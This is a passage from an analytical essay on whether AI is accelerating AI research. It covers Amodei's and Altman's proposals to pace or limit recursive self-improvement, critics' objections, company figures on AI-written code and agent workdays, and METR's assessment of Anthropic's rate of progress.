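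The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI. Fourteen days for each would gain only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. He now thinks that 85 km/h would be a fairer figure and that the driver should stop the car.

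Häggström's estimate is generous to Amodei because he assumes nothing improves during the wait. On the same assumption, waiting 60 days for each generation would add 360 days, which is about the least that Amodei thinks would help. Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their rivals do.

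### Altman's "how fast and how far"

Altman did not propose slowing down in his 2025 essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), he and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

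He went further in the December podcast, saying he was not very confident that full RSI would go well for people and that there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it may go. He called this a regretful conclusion and described himself as a natural-born accelerationist, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*.

Altman's limit on how far AI may go is a bigger restriction than Amodei's waiting period between models, which would still let AI reach any level of ability eventually. Altman's limit would apply even if progress were slow, because he worries that people will no longer understand AI well enough to predict and control it. He doesn't expect the limit to last forever, since he thinks people will get smarter too. The limit would be harder to enforce than a 60-day wait, because there is no agreed way to measure how much smarter an AI is than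 people.

Altman also said these limits mattered more to him than a rule that everyone should get to use a model before its maker uses it for automated research. Amodei's waiting period could have much the same effect as that rule if companies released their models during the wait. So both want to restrict full RSI, but they may disagree on how.

It is also unclear who would set Altman's limits. Sanders reports that Altman wants governments to set them, while Stanciuc reports that Altman wants the laboratories to agree on them among themselves, and quotes him as asking for "common limits". If the limits have to be common, OpenAI could carry on as before until its competitors agreed to them.

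### Why not stop altogether?

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

He also believes that Anthropic makes the rest of the industry safer by example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in it. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, which speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because rivals copy the race to superintelligence as well as the safety practices, and he considers even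 Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate".

Much of the disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States could not slow down for that long on its own without losing its lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

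Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a good reason for democracies not to stop alone for years, but a much weaker one against a deal that China also kept. His September plan does include coordination with authoritarian governments, although he warns that their compliance would be difficult to verify. If a year or two of extra safety work is enough, the United States might be able to take that time without a deal. If Lifland is right about the time needed, Amodei's plan would depend on the agreement he expects to be hardest to reach.

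## What company records and an outside assessment show

The company data behind Amodei's September claim of faster progress mostly measure activity, such as how much code engineers merge or how long AI agents run. Activity can increase a lot without the models improving any faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring progress.

### More code

In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code, but it gave two baselines for the comparison. The opening of the article compares the present with 2021–2025, while the detailed account compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The second is more plausible because code per engineer stayed flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and make the multiple smaller.

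As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and edit code.

Some of the extra code is for work that people would never have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so Claude didn't save the company that much work.

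The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generates 75% of new code across Google, up from 25% in October 2024. At Google DeepMind, according to figures reported in November, AI made 91.3% of code changes. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code) were fully autonomous, so people apparently had some part in the other 88%.

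Kavukcuoglu credits RSI with the gains in Gemini 4, Google DeepMind's latest model. Neither percentage can confirm that, because a share of code doesn't measure how good the model would have been if people had written more of the code. Writing code may also no longer be the slow part. Google Cloud reports that a team in Google's Office of the CTO found its bottleneck had moved to reviewing and integrating code, after one proposed change grew too large for any one reviewer to understand.

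### Busier agents

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio is about 25 agent-hours per human workday, slightly more than one agent running day and night for each researcher. The measure counts all running time equally, including time spent on dead ends, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in scientific output.

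OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since its records began in January 2025. But the company had many more chips by then, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

OpenAI said in the same report that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Over the previous six months, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would also work under human supervision, so reaching the goal would not by itself mean that AI could improve itself without people.

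The agents do some kinds of work much more than others. OpenAI sorted their output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs. One team even stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities. However, that share is a poor guide to how much planning the agents influence, since a decision takes far fewer words than a program.

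In a second report, in November, OpenAI said that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rate measures ability more directly than running time does, but researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change. The doubling understates the improvement if they gave the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned which tasks to keep for themselves. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem.

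### Better at research, if people set the goal

In one of Anthropic's fixed tests, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the original code was, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The human comparison also covers no more than eight hours of work. METR (2026) raised this problem in July, noting that most such tests have no human baseline or only one of 8 or 40 hours, and that their tasks often don't resemble research on the most advanced models.

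Anthropic left more to the agents in another experiment, asking them how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

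Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement, which Hassabis and Salvaggio both doubt that AI has. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

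The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, so the comparison favored the models. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. The improvement between November and April is still evidence that Claude's judgement is getting better, at least as rated by a Claude judge. But the test measured choosing the next step in an investigation, which is much easier than choosing what to investigate.

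### Two years' progress in one

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spend eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

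METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on the index have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, or about two years' progress in one. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Depending on how METR analysed the data, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would make 1.9 too high, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which could make 1.4 too low. METR settles on about 2, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

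Part of the acceleration may also be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a jump with the release of Mythos and no other change of pace. The unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. But a LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fits the data quite well. If so, part of the extra progress came from a gain that might not happen again, and the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's headline figure.

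METR's figure applies to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade. Progress may have been slower on messier work, in which case the acceleration would be of the narrow kind that Cunningham and colleagues thought possible.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. At that share, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

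Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration. New ideas from people could still explain it. On the public version of the index, the best reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models, according to Epoch AI. A new way of training can therefore more than double the pace without AI doing the research.

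METR needed evidence from inside Anthropic to attribute the acceleration to AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is therefore the judgement of people who saw a great deal of evidence but may not have found it decisive.

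METR did not find full recursive self-improvement. It reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could.

### Why eight times the code might mean twice the progress

Anthropic's code output has risen much more than its rate of progress. The comparison is rough, because each figure has its own baseline.

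| What rose | Increase | Measured when | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | April to June 2026 | 2024 |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output | about 4 times | March 2026 | Working without AI |
| Pace of progress on Anthropic's index | 1.9 times | Since October 2025 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a gap like this is to be expected. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She infers from the doubling of progress how much faster researchers must be working.

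Progress comes from both chips and software, so if chip progress has not sped up, software has to account for the whole speedup. If each used to contribute half, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Better software requires both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour if the computing power for experiments is unchanged. To double or triple the pace of software progress, researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about ten times. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

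The following table applies the same model to the future, assuming that chips and software used to contribute equally. It leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up in researchers' work | Speed-up in software progress | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5.5 times |

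An eightfold speed-up would make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, which matches METR's estimate. The match is partly luck, since eight times the code almost certainly isn't eight times the research, and the equal weights are assumed. But the model shows that a large rise in code and a modest rise in progress can happen together.

The gap suggests that something other than writing code limits progress, but it doesn't show what the bottleneck is or how large it is. Limits on chips for experiments, human review or research judgement would each produce a gap like this, as would a lot of code that wasn't much needed.

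METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is consistent with Cotra's model, in which a shortage of experiments reduces the benefit of faster researchers but never stops progress from speeding up. It is harder to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic result, in which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how thoroughly METR examined them or how close any of them is.

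### Why none of this gives r

Estimating r, the returns to research, requires knowing how much total research effort has grown and how much software has improved as a result. Lines of code and agents' running time are poor measures of effort, and METR's index combines the effects of software and chips. Cotra's tenfold speed-up can't substitute for the missing measurements, because she derived it from METR's estimate of progress using assumptions about returns.

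A doubled pace is also compatible with an r above or below 1. If AI suddenly made researchers ten times as fast, progress would jump whatever the value of r. Whether the pace then kept rising would depend on r, on how much of the work AI did and on how many chips the company added.

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of data at the higher pace can't establish that the acceleration will compound. Several more years' data would help, but by then the outcome might already be known.

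### Where the chips went when OpenAI restricted a model

OpenAI's September report also has some evidence on deliberate limits. On August 7, the company found early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities and required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

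This covers one week at one company, and chips working on a weaker model may contribute less to progress. Still, it supports Gould and Bostock's assumption that a company barred from using its newest model would carry on with the next best. Their low estimate for Amodei's waiting period is based on that assumption. OpenAI concludes that discussions about pacing should cover what happens to the chips that a restriction frees.

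### Do the figures serve the companies?

Eryk Salvaggio argues that talk of RSI serves the companies' interests. The way they have used their own figures gives this some support. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, an essay about how customers spend more as they find more value in AI. The essay uses the figure as an example of what agents can do for a business. Anthropic published its figures in the months before it planned to sell shares, and a company whose product helps to improve itself is attractive to investors.

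The companies undermine their own numbers, which they would have little reason to do if they only wanted to impress people. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code an overstatement and thinks its staff's estimate of a fourfold gain was too high. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably be slower than its measures of activity suggest, and admits that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

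Anthropic also understated its acceleration when it was close to a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

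METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thinks Anthropic already has. A company may want to convince investors that progress is fast and regulators that it is under control, so self-interest can bias its figures in either direction.

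Salvaggio's criticism is weaker against METR. Anthropic invited the assessment, but METR took no payment for it beyond free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. METR has also criticised the company before, finding in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the staff survey it cited was little evidence of the overall risk (METR, 2026). METR does not seem to have sought a dramatic result, since Mowshowitz says its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

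METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic decides what METR may publish. If the acceleration is real, Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a good reason for the redactions, but Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report.
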